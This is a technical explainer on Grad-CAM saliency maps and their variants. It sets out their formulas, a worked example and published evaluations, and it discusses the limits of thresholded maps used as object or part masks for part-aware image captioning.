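# Grad-CAM maps as object masks, and their use in captioning object parts

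## What a saliency map is, and what part-aware captioning asks for

A saliency map scores each place in an image by how much it mattered to a model's output. Software usually overlays the scores on the image in colour, with red for high scores and blue for low ones. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most common ways to compute such a map. Keeping only the pixels that score above a chosen threshold turns the map into a mask, which marks the pixels that supposedly belong to an object or to part of one. Researchers have used these masks to find objects without training on their locations, to check what an image classifier relies on, and to tell a captioning model which region to describe.

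*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak that a network labels correctly. The Grad-CAM map, which is meant to show where in the photograph the evidence for that label lies, falls mainly on the bird's body. The male is a vivid blue, but so is the Grandala, another species among the network's classes, and the two differ mainly in the colour of their wings. When Zhang and colleagues computed the map for "Grandala" from the same photograph, it was almost the same. The blue body had raised the scores of both species, so it could not be what separated them. Somebody glancing at the overlay would find it reasonable but learn nothing about the wings.

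### Feature maps, class scores and gradients

Grad-CAM was first developed for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Together, the sums form a grid called a feature map, or channel, which shows where the filter responds. A layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, which the next layer takes as its input. Later layers therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to show which inputs activate a given feature map. Some feature maps respond to recognisable things such as object parts, but ordinary training doesn't force any one channel to represent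 a particular part, such as a beak.

Feature maps preserve location only coarsely. In the networks used in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, and a small bird's whole bill may fit inside one. Many networks then pass the maps to fully connected layers, which mix all positions together and so lose location. *Grad-CAM* therefore takes its maps from the last convolutional layer, which captures complex patterns and still preserves their positions.

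At its end the network produces one number for each class it knows. This is the class score, often called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. The choice matters because the probability of "Blue Grosbeak" can go up when only the score of "Grandala" goes down, with no new evidence for a grosbeak. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using raw scores when they generated images typical of a class.

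A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one number inside the network, or one pixel, changes slightly and everything else stays as it was. If raising a value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient there is about 2. A single pass backwards through the network, known as backpropagation, gives the gradients for all the values at once. Simonyan and colleagues built an early saliency map directly from them. Near a given image $I_0$ they replaced the network by a straight-line approximation,

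$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

and scored each pixel by the size of its entry in $w$, taking the largest of the three colour values. A high score marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. Grad-CAM takes gradients with respect to feature maps instead of pixels, and uses them to weight the maps before adding them up.

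A gradient describes how the network responds to tiny changes around one image, not what would happen if the wings were missing. To find that out, a researcher can cover the wings and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* reports this sort of test, with portions of the input blocked out. The result can disagree with the gradient. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such maps, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution.

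### Patches, captioners and matching scores

Many newer models have no convolutional feature maps to weight. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares called patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels cut into squares of side $P$ gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

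patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector), adds a vector that encodes its position, and passes the sequence through layers of attention, in which every patch can draw information from every other. A convolutional filter covers only a neighbourhood. After several attention layers, by contrast, the vector in the place of the bird's tail may carry information from its head or from the sky. Anyone who draws a map from patches has to bear this in mind.

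A captioner is a model that writes a sentence about an image. BLIP, developed at Salesforce (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), is a convenient example because it can both write captions and judge them. A vision transformer first encodes the image as patch vectors. A text decoder then writes the caption, starting from a marker for the beginning of a sentence. It uses the image and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, adds one to the sentence, and repeats this until it selects an end marker. It may aim for the most probable sentence or draw at random from the likelier words. Li and colleagues trained the decoder to give a high probability to the captions that accompanied the images.

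The decoder links words to image patches through cross-attention, a table of weights that indicate how strongly each word draws on each patch. *Visual Analytics for Efficient Image Exploration and User-Guided Image Captioning* (2023) used the corresponding table in BLIP's matching component to study these links. Each word also has a probability, and therefore a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for whole captions by using the logarithm of the caption's probability in place of a class score.

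The other half of BLIP deals with image-text matching. An image-text matching score is a vision-language model's number for how well a text fits an image. An early form of it appears in Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, who took an existing image network, left its weights unchanged and used it to turn an image $v$ into a vector $\theta(v)$. They trained a second network to turn a text $t$ into a vector $\varphi(t)$, and then multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and summed:

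$$F(v,t) = \theta(v)^{T}\varphi(t)$$

This design combines the image and text only at the last step. BLIP also has a matching head, which decides whether an image and text match using a joint encoding, where the representation of each word already includes information from the image patches. *HNC* (2026), a paper on training with deliberately misleading captions, describes the head as a yes-or-no classifier that produces the similarity score. For many of the head's mismatched training examples, Li and colleagues chose hard pairs, which the model scored as similar.

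With such a score, the classes no longer have to be fixed in advance. A user can type "chestnut wingbars" and compute a map of the regions that raise the phrase's matching score.

### Three questions that one overlay seems to answer

Merlin, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird identification tool, gives a bird's location separately from its species score, whereas a saliency map combines the two. According to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*, the model draws a box around each bird it finds and gives each box a species and a score for how well that species fits. Neither the box nor the score shows which feathers contributed to the identification.

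People may take a coloured overlay on the photograph to show where the object is, and also which region the model used. The object's location depends only on the photograph, so a person can check the overlay against a drawn outline of the bird. The region used depends on the model. Two networks can give the same photograph the same label for different reasons, and one of them may have relied on the branch. Eshghi and colleagues accordingly define localisation as agreement with boxes, masks, object parts or expert annotations, and faithfulness as whether the highlighted evidence really matters to the output. They add that "a visually sharp map can be unfaithful". Conversely, a faithful map may expose an unwanted shortcut.

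A saliency map can locate an object but miss the part that distinguishes it from similar objects. In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021), a standard network mistakes an Orange-crowned Warbler for a Nashville Warbler. Its map highlights the belly, which is yellow in both species, rather than the throat, which would have told the two apart. The map is still acceptable for locating the bird. In another of the paper's examples, the same network mistakes a piece of background for the tail, so the map's location is wrong too.

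Depending on its wording, a caption may describe a different region from the one the captioner used, although people may take the overlay to show both. Selvaraju and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a pizza, a man and a woman. The caption left out the woman, and the Grad-CAM map covered the pizza and the man but not the woman, so the region described and the region used seem to coincide. But a captioner might write "on a branch" chiefly because birds in its training captions so often sit on branches. The phrase would then describe the branch even though the branch's pixels had contributed little.

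Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, trained a convolutional network on more than 10,000 bird species to compare their forms. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole bird and left out the background. Sun concluded that the network was focusing on the birds, and that the vectors taken from it could represent shape, plumage and colour. The maps give some support to the first conclusion, but the second needs other evidence, because a network that relied on colour alone could produce the same maps.

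### What a part-aware caption contains

Part-aware captioning means writing captions that name and describe the parts of an object, ideally with each description tied to the place it refers to. For example, "a blue bird with a thick silver bill, chestnut bars on its wings and a blue belly" fits far fewer photographs than "a small bird on a branch", and could be useful to a birdwatcher. The details match the male on All About Birds' *Blue Grosbeak* page.

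Feinglass and Yang (2024), in *TROPE*, draw much the same contrast. Captions in general collections tend to describe the objects in a scene, their attributes and their interactions, while captions for birds or flowers that resemble each other have to describe their parts. "On" and "in" are more frequent in general captions, and "with", "has" and "have" are more frequent in those about birds and flowers. One of the paper's own captions, of a bird over the sea, lists a gray head, a small eye, a black beak, a gray body and brown, outstretched wings.

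Human writers need instructions to produce such sentences. Reed and colleagues had online workers write ten descriptions of each of their bird and flower images. Each description had to be at least ten words long and cover only visual appearance. The workers were told not to name the species, even if they knew it, or describe the background or any action. A diagram gave them the names of parts, including details such as the tarsus, a section of a bird's leg. "A small bird on a branch" breaks two of these rules because it has only six words and mentions the background.

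The ban on species names also matters for captioning models. A model that recognised a Blue Grosbeak could add "blue wings and a blue belly" from what it had learned about the name, without using the pixels of the wings. That caption would be wrong for a female, which All About Birds describes as cinnamon-coloured. Tying each phrase to a place in the image lets a reader check it.

"Part-aware image captioning" covers several lines of work rather than one established method, and each uses masks for a different purpose.

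- A mask can explain a caption that already exists, by marking the region that raised the probability of "beak". A neighbouring line of work explains labels in words. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) accounts for the label "Common Yellowthroat" by the yellow throat, the grey underparts and the bill, and shows an attention map for those attributes.
- It can steer a caption before the model writes it. Mogadala, Shen and Klakow (2020), in *Integrating Image Captioning with Rule-based Entity Masking*, observed that people have difficulty telling which objects a caption stands for. Their model first selects, through a mask that people can read, the entities to include, and then writes about those.
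- It can mark the part that the model should describe, which is a case of region captioning, the writing of a description for one marked region instead of the whole image. For *PartConcepts* (2026), a method for generating images from part descriptions, the researchers cut part regions out of training images and had a vision-language model caption the pieces. In *ExCap3D* (2025), which captions objects in scanned rooms, the model also receives a picture of the whole object with a red box around the part, since a small crop on its own gives a poor caption. A language model then merges the part descriptions into one.

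Grad-CAM is only one possible source of these masks. *ExCap3D* starts from outlines produced by SAM, a general segmentation model. Mogadala and colleagues mask entities in a list rather than pixels, and Feinglass and Yang get their parts from an object detector.

### Intersection over union

To compare a mask with the true outline of an object, researchers mostly use intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

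$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an object drawn on squared paper fills a block four squares wide and four high, or 16 squares. Its mask is a block of the same size, shifted one square right and one square down. The two blocks share a three-by-three area, or 9 squares, and together cover 16 + 16 − 9 = 23. The IoU is the shared area divided by the total area covered, which is 9/23, or about 0.39. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. The measure is stricter than it may seem, since this mask covers more than half of the object and still scores below 0.4.

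Small parts get the lowest IoU. If the bill takes up 2 squares and the mask is a 16-square block that contains it, the IoU for the bill is 2/16, or 0.125, even though the mask covers the whole bill. For deciding which object a part belongs to, it works better to divide the shared area by the area of the part's box alone. Feinglass and Yang do this, and assign the part to the object if the result is above 0.5. The bill in the example would score 1.

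IoU is still the usual score for part masks. *ArtReveal* (2026), a method for modelling objects with movable parts, such as ovens, uses IoU to match each true part to one predicted mask. It averages the scores over the parts, then over the photographs.

IoU depends on which outline the mask is compared with. A mask confined to the grosbeak's wings would score badly against the outline of the whole bird, even though the wings are where the grosbeak differs from the Grandala.

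## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Grad-CAM extends class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM needs no gradients, and most of Grad-CAM's arithmetic follows from CAM's.

### Class activation mapping

CAM works only on a network with a particular ending. The network averages each feature map of its last convolutional layer over all positions, a step known as global average pooling, so that every channel shrinks to one number. A single linear layer then computes the class score from these averages, with one learned weight for each pair of channel and class. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that links channel $k$ to class $c$. Then

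$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$$

A linear layer normally adds a constant as well, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected classification.

These formulas only multiply and add, so the order of the sums doesn't matter. Instead of averaging each channel and then combining the channels, one can combine the channels at each cell and average over the cells at the end:

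$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so each cell's value divided by $Z$ is that position's positive or negative contribution to the score. All classes share the same feature maps and differ only in their weights. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

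Averaging each feature map encourages the network to respond to more of the object, because every part that a channel picks out raises the average. If the network kept only the largest value in each map, the score would depend on one cell per map, and training would do little to make the network respond to the rest of the object. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network both ways, the two versions classified about equally well, but the averaging version located objects better.

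Many well-known networks of the time did not have this ending. The image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, for example, passed their last feature maps through several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer, the averaging step and a linear layer, then retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. The share of images whose top-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 percent for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error down to 44.9 percent. The map also describes the rebuilt network and not the original, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a classifier already in use.

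### From the class score back to the feature maps

Selvaraju and colleagues found a way to compute one weight per channel in networks with almost any final layers, without changing or retraining them. Their method, Grad-CAM, has six steps.

1. Run the photograph forward through the network, and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer as well as the class scores. An ordinary classifier returns only the scores, so Birchfield (2026), in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision*, writes a network that returns both.
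2. Choose a class and run backpropagation from its score, before softmax, to those feature maps. The backward pass starts with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all the others. It gives one gradient for each cell of each channel.
3. Average each channel's gradients over all its cells. The average is the channel weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
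5. Replace every negative value in the sum with zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, and rescale the values to between 0 and 1 for display.

Step 3 gives the channel weight $\alpha^c_k$, and steps 4 and 5 give the map $L_c$:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Networks such as VGG also apply it to their feature maps, which therefore contain no negative values, so the sum can be negative only in cells where a channel with a negative weight is active.

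A positive channel weight means that more of the channel's pattern would raise the class score, and a negative weight means that it would lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrated this with a network trained to recognise places, using an existing method that names each channel after the concept it responds to. For "book store", the channels with the highest weights included those for books and shelves, and the channels with the most negative weights included those for sky, road, water and cars.

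As with CAM, changing the class changes only the weights. Two classes with similar channel weights get nearly the same map, which is how the maps for the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala could look almost identical.

Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas covering the image piece by piece takes a new forward pass for every piece.

The rescaling in step 6 removes information about how strong the evidence for a class is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, with changes too small to see, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a map can have a bright region for a class with almost no probability.

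### The proof that Grad-CAM contains CAM

On a network with CAM's ending, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues proved this, and Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, derive the main step more directly. Substituting the averages into the formula for the class score gives

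$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

Each value $A^k_{ij}$ appears in this sum once, multiplied by $w^c_k / Z$. The gradient is therefore the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Averaging $Z$ equal numbers changes nothing, so the channel weight is also $w^c_k / Z$, and

$$\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k = \frac{1}{Z} M_c$$

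Rescaling the map for display removes the factor $1/Z$. Before the ReLU, the cells of the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score, whereas the cells of the CAM map average to it.

The proof depends on which layers follow the feature maps. If the network has several fully connected layers there, the gradients depend on the photograph and can differ from cell to cell. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight in such a network as a "partial linearization" of the later layers, meaning that it comes from a straight-line approximation of those layers around the given photograph. Simonyan and colleagues used a similar approximation for a whole network. The cells then need not add up to the score, and averaging the gradients can make the map highlight positions that the network did not use. Draelos and Carin built their own method to remove this fault.

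### A worked example

Take a last convolutional layer with only two channels, each a grid of three by three cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The gradient of the class score is 0.5 in every cell of the first channel and −0.5 in every cell of the second. The averages are then also 0.5 and −0.5, and these are the channel weights. The centre cell of the map is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The top left cell is 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The same sum for all nine cells gives

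$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} -1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

These cells add up to 3, which should be the class score if the network has CAM's ending. This can be checked with the formula for $S_c$. The linear layer's weights are nine times the gradients, or 4.5 and −4.5. The two feature maps add up to 11 and 5, so their averages are 11/9 and 5/9. The score is 4.5 × 11/9 − 4.5 × 5/9 = 5.5 − 2.5 = 3.

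The ReLU then removes the one negative value:

$$L_c = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The cells now add up to 4.5, more than the score, because the map no longer includes the evidence against the class. Dividing each cell by the largest value, 2, gives display values of 1 in the centre, 0.5 to the right and below, and 0.25 above.

Five cells of the final map are zero and look the same on a coloured overlay, but they are zero for different reasons. In the top right and bottom left corners, neither channel responds. In the middle left and bottom right cells, both channels respond equally and their contributions cancel. The top left cell has the strongest evidence against the class, and Grad-CAM sets its negative sum to zero.

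### Testing the design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues tested several of these choices by changing one at a time and measuring the top-1 localisation error on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. An image counts as an error if the network's top-scoring class is wrong or the box around the largest highlighted region misses the object.

| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localisation error (%) |
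|---|---|
| As designed | 59.65 |
| Without the ReLU | 74.98 |
| With the absolute value of each gradient | 58.19 |
| With the largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96 |

The errors are high partly because a wrong label counts as an error however good the box is. They were also measured on a single crop of each photograph. With ten crops, the standard design had an error of 56.51 percent.

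Dropping the ReLU did by far the most damage. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values tend to mark places that belong to other classes in the image. These values would fall below any positive threshold, so they probably distort the box through rescaling. If the software rescales the unrectified map of the worked example so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, every cell that held a zero rises to 0.43. Eight of the nine cells would then exceed the threshold for the box, 15 percent of the maximum, compared with four when the ReLU is kept.

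Taking absolute values lowered the error by about 1.5 points, so the published design is not the best by this measure. In the worked example, both weights would become 0.5, and the top left cell would change from −1.5 to 1.5. Evidence against the class would appear almost as bright as the strongest evidence for it. This adds little to the error because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. Whatever the channels respond to is then likely to be on the object. They add that the maps made with absolute values looked slightly worse. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a map that ignores signs could not reliably separate the two.

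Averaging the gradients and taking their maximum gave results only 0.31 points apart, which is weak evidence for either. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the average because a single noisy gradient affects it less. In a network that ends the way CAM requires, the two are equal because every cell of a channel has the same gradient.

### Why the last layer, and what its grid loses

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and the maps from layers closer to the input located the cat less well. This is partly because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so it can't favour one position within a channel over another. A channel in an early layer may respond to an edge or a patch of texture that both the cat and the dog in the image have, so no weight for that channel will separate the animals.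 In a late layer, some channels respond mostly to cats, and Grad-CAM can give those channels more weight.

They found the same pattern in residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it to later layers. In a 200-layer version, the maps located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last group of layers, which share one grid size, but failed in earlier groups with larger grids.

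The drawback of using the last layer is its coarse grid. A 14 by 14 grid has 196 cells, so an object that fills 5 percent of the photograph gets about ten of them. Step 6 enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. This produces a smooth blob but adds no detail. GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, has an even coarser final grid of 7 by 7. Zhou and colleagues removed some of its layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, and the modified network located objects better but classified them slightly worse.

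Grad-CAM's coarse maps capture thin objects least well. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as rough starting points for training a network to label every pixel. In one photograph, the network missed the bicycles, and they suggest that the frames were too thin for a 14-by-14 grid. In another, it marked the faces of two people but not their clothes. They suspect that the map covered only the faces because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. A finer grid might have helped with the bicycles, but it would not have added the clothes.

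### Guided Grad-CAM

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined the map with Guided Backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients for individual pixels. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the input was negative on the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients. This leaves the pixels that activate channels, and the resulting picture shows crisp outlines and textures. But the picture barely depends on the class, so for a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer, the pictures for the two classes are nearly identical.

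Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. For "tiger cat", the product keeps the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes and removes the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that the stripes help explain why the network chose that kind of cat.

The stripes are weak evidence for that reading, since they may appear only because the cat has stripes. Draelos and Carin cite earlier work which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph. They also cite tests in which Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, while plain Grad-CAM passed the same tests. Within Guided Grad-CAM, only the coarse map carries much information about the class.

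Selvaraju and colleagues also tried changing the backward pass in Grad-CAM. With the guided rule, the localisation error fell slightly, to 59.14 percent, but the maps separated the classes less well. With the rule from deconvolution, which blocks negative gradients and ignores the sign of the ReLU's input, the error rose to 83.95 percent. They concluded that negative gradients help distinguish the classes.

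### Evidence against a class

The same computation can show which regions count against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging:

$$\tilde{\alpha}^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \left(-\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The remaining steps stay the same. Since the channel weights all change sign, so does the weighted sum, and the ReLU now keeps exactly the cells that it discarded before. No second backward pass is necessary. In the worked example the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and the map is

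$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the highlighted region should raise the network's confidence in the class. In the example, setting the top left cell to zero in both channels removes a contribution of −1.5 and raises the score from 3 to 4.5. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, the gradients predict such a rise but don't guarantee it.

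## Later variants and versions for transformers and image-text models

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients, and takes its feature maps from a single layer. Most later variants change the channel weighting or the layers used, and a few merge several finished maps into one. In the formulas for these variants, $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the value $A^k_{ij}$.

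### Weighting gradients place by place

Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, which puts small objects at a disadvantage. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each. The maps have a value of 1 in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively and 0 everywhere else, and the gradients follow the same pattern. The channel weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest region appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, even though the network responded equally strongly to both. In a photograph of several dogs, different channels may respond to different dogs, and some of the dogs can then fade from the map.

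Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_i\sum_j a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{(g^k_{ij})^2}{2(g^k_{ij})^2 + (g^k_{ij})^3\sum_l\sum_m A^k_{lm}}$$

The coefficients $a^k_{ij}$ come from the second and third derivatives of the exponential of the class score. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, these derivatives are powers of the ordinary gradient, so Grad-CAM++, like Grad-CAM, needs only one backward pass. The exponential multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the map is rescaled.

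In the example, each coefficient for a map with $n$ active cells is $1/(2+n)$, and the channel weight is $n/(2+n)$. The three weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the largest region is less than twice as bright as the smallest.

Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, so its map covers a larger area than Grad-CAM's but includes places where some channels count as evidence against the class. In the worked example of the two three-by-three feature maps, the second channel had a gradient of −0.5 everywhere, so Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of zero. The middle left and bottom right cells, where the two channels cancelled out in Grad-CAM, now have a quarter of the maximum value.

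Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested both methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with boxes drawn around 20 kinds of object. They kept the parts of each map above a quarter of its maximum and got an average IoU of 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested a different network on the same collection in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, and Grad-CAM++ again had the higher IoU, 0.43 against 0.38. But in the median photograph, 64.5 percent of the Grad-CAM++ map's total brightness fell inside the boxes, compared with 71.2 percent for Grad-CAM.

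LayerCAM, from 2021, does without the channel weight altogether. It multiplies each value in a feature map by the positive part of its own gradient, then adds up the channels:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})\,A^k_{ij}\right)$$

LayerCAM can use earlier layers because it weights each cell by its own positive gradient. Suppose a channel in an early layer responds to edges of fur and has the value 2 in one cell on a cat and in one cell on a dog. The gradient of the "cat" score is 0.4 in the cat's cell, −0.4 in the dog's cell and zero elsewhere. These gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight. LayerCAM gives the cat's cell 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the dog's cell zero. It adds maps from several depths together because, as Eshghi and colleagues explain, shallow layers supply fine detail and deep layers supply evidence about the class.

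Gradients tend to be noisier in the early layers, and LayerCAM has no averaging to smooth them. Like Grad-CAM++, it drops the evidence against the class. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM also multiplies gradients by activations at each location, but it keeps the negative gradients.

### Masking the image instead of taking gradients

A gradient can be close to zero even where the evidence matters. Once a network is nearly certain of a class, a little more of a pattern hardly moves the output, although removing the pattern would lower it. Score-CAM avoids gradients by changing the image and running the network again:

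1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the photograph by each enlarged map, which leaves visible only the regions where that channel responds.
4. Run each masked photograph through the network and read the score of the chosen class.
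5. Turn the scores into weights with softmax, and add up the feature maps with those weights.

If $M^k$ is the enlarged map of channel $k$, $I$ the photograph and $f_c$ the score of class $c$, the result is

$$L_c = \sum_k \beta_k A^k, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{e^{f_c(I \odot M^k)}}{\sum_m e^{f_c(I \odot M^m)}}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Some descriptions use the change in score from a blank image instead of the score itself. The weights come out the same, because softmax ignores a constant subtracted from every score.

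Softmax weights are never negative, so no channel can count against the class. Suppose the two channels of the worked example get scores of 3 and 1 when they mask the photograph. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The top left cell, which held the strongest evidence against the class, then gets a value of 0.12 × 3 = 0.36, which is positive, though much smaller than the 3.52 in the centre.

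Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, describe Score-CAM's maps as covering objects more completely than Grad-CAM's, but with blurred boundaries and lost detail. Score-CAM is also slow, because it needs a separate forward pass for every channel. On their hardware, Grad-CAM took 0.023 seconds per image on average and Score-CAM took 3.378 seconds, almost 150 times as long.

### Fusion-CAM and SVD-Fusion CAM

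Fusion-CAM tries to get the advantages of both approaches by merging a Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map. It first sets the faintest 10 percent of the Grad-CAM map's pixels to zero, to remove noise. It then masks the photograph with each map in turn and measures how far the class score rises above that of an all-black image. These two numbers serve as weights for adding the maps together. The method then weights this combined map in the same way, and merges it once more with the weighted Score-CAM map, pixel by pixel. With $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the two maps and $d$ for the difference between them at a pixel, the rule is

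$$L = (1-d)\max(L_1,L_2) + d\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}, \qquad d = |L_1-L_2|$$

Dekdegue and colleagues describe this as reinforcing the places where the maps agree and softening those where they conflict. The formula simplifies to $\max(L_1,L_2) - d^2/2$, so the softening is mild. A pixel with 0.8 in both maps keeps 0.8, and one with 0.8 in one map and 0 in the other still gets 0.48. Fusion-CAM therefore mostly widens the coverage, and a region that only one map marks by mistake remains visible.

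When Dekdegue and colleagues showed a network only the highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs, its confidence fell by an average of 13 percent with Fusion-CAM's highlighting, 20 percent with Score-CAM's and 26 percent with Grad-CAM's. This test favours Fusion-CAM because Fusion-CAM sets its weights by masking the photograph and reading the network's score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave the measure out of their evaluation because earlier work had found a flaw in it. Fusion-CAM takes 3.478 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent computing Score-CAM, and Dekdegue and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks.

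SVD-Fusion CAM, despite its similar name, combines layers rather than methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arrange all the gradients of a layer in one table, with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces each column by its average, which assumes that a channel matters equally everywhere. SVD-Fusion CAM instead applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a table as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first. If it keeps only the strongest pattern, the gradients become

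$$\hat g^k_{ij} = \sigma\, u_{ij}\, v_k$$

where $v_k$ is a weight for each channel, $u_{ij}$ is a spatial pattern that all channels share and $\sigma$ is the pattern's strength. The method multiplies these cleaned-up gradients by the feature maps place by place, adds up the channels and applies a ReLU. Grad-CAM corresponds to a flat spatial pattern. In a network with CAM's ending, the gradients of the last layer really are flat, and the two methods give the same map there. Any improvement must then come from an earlier layer.

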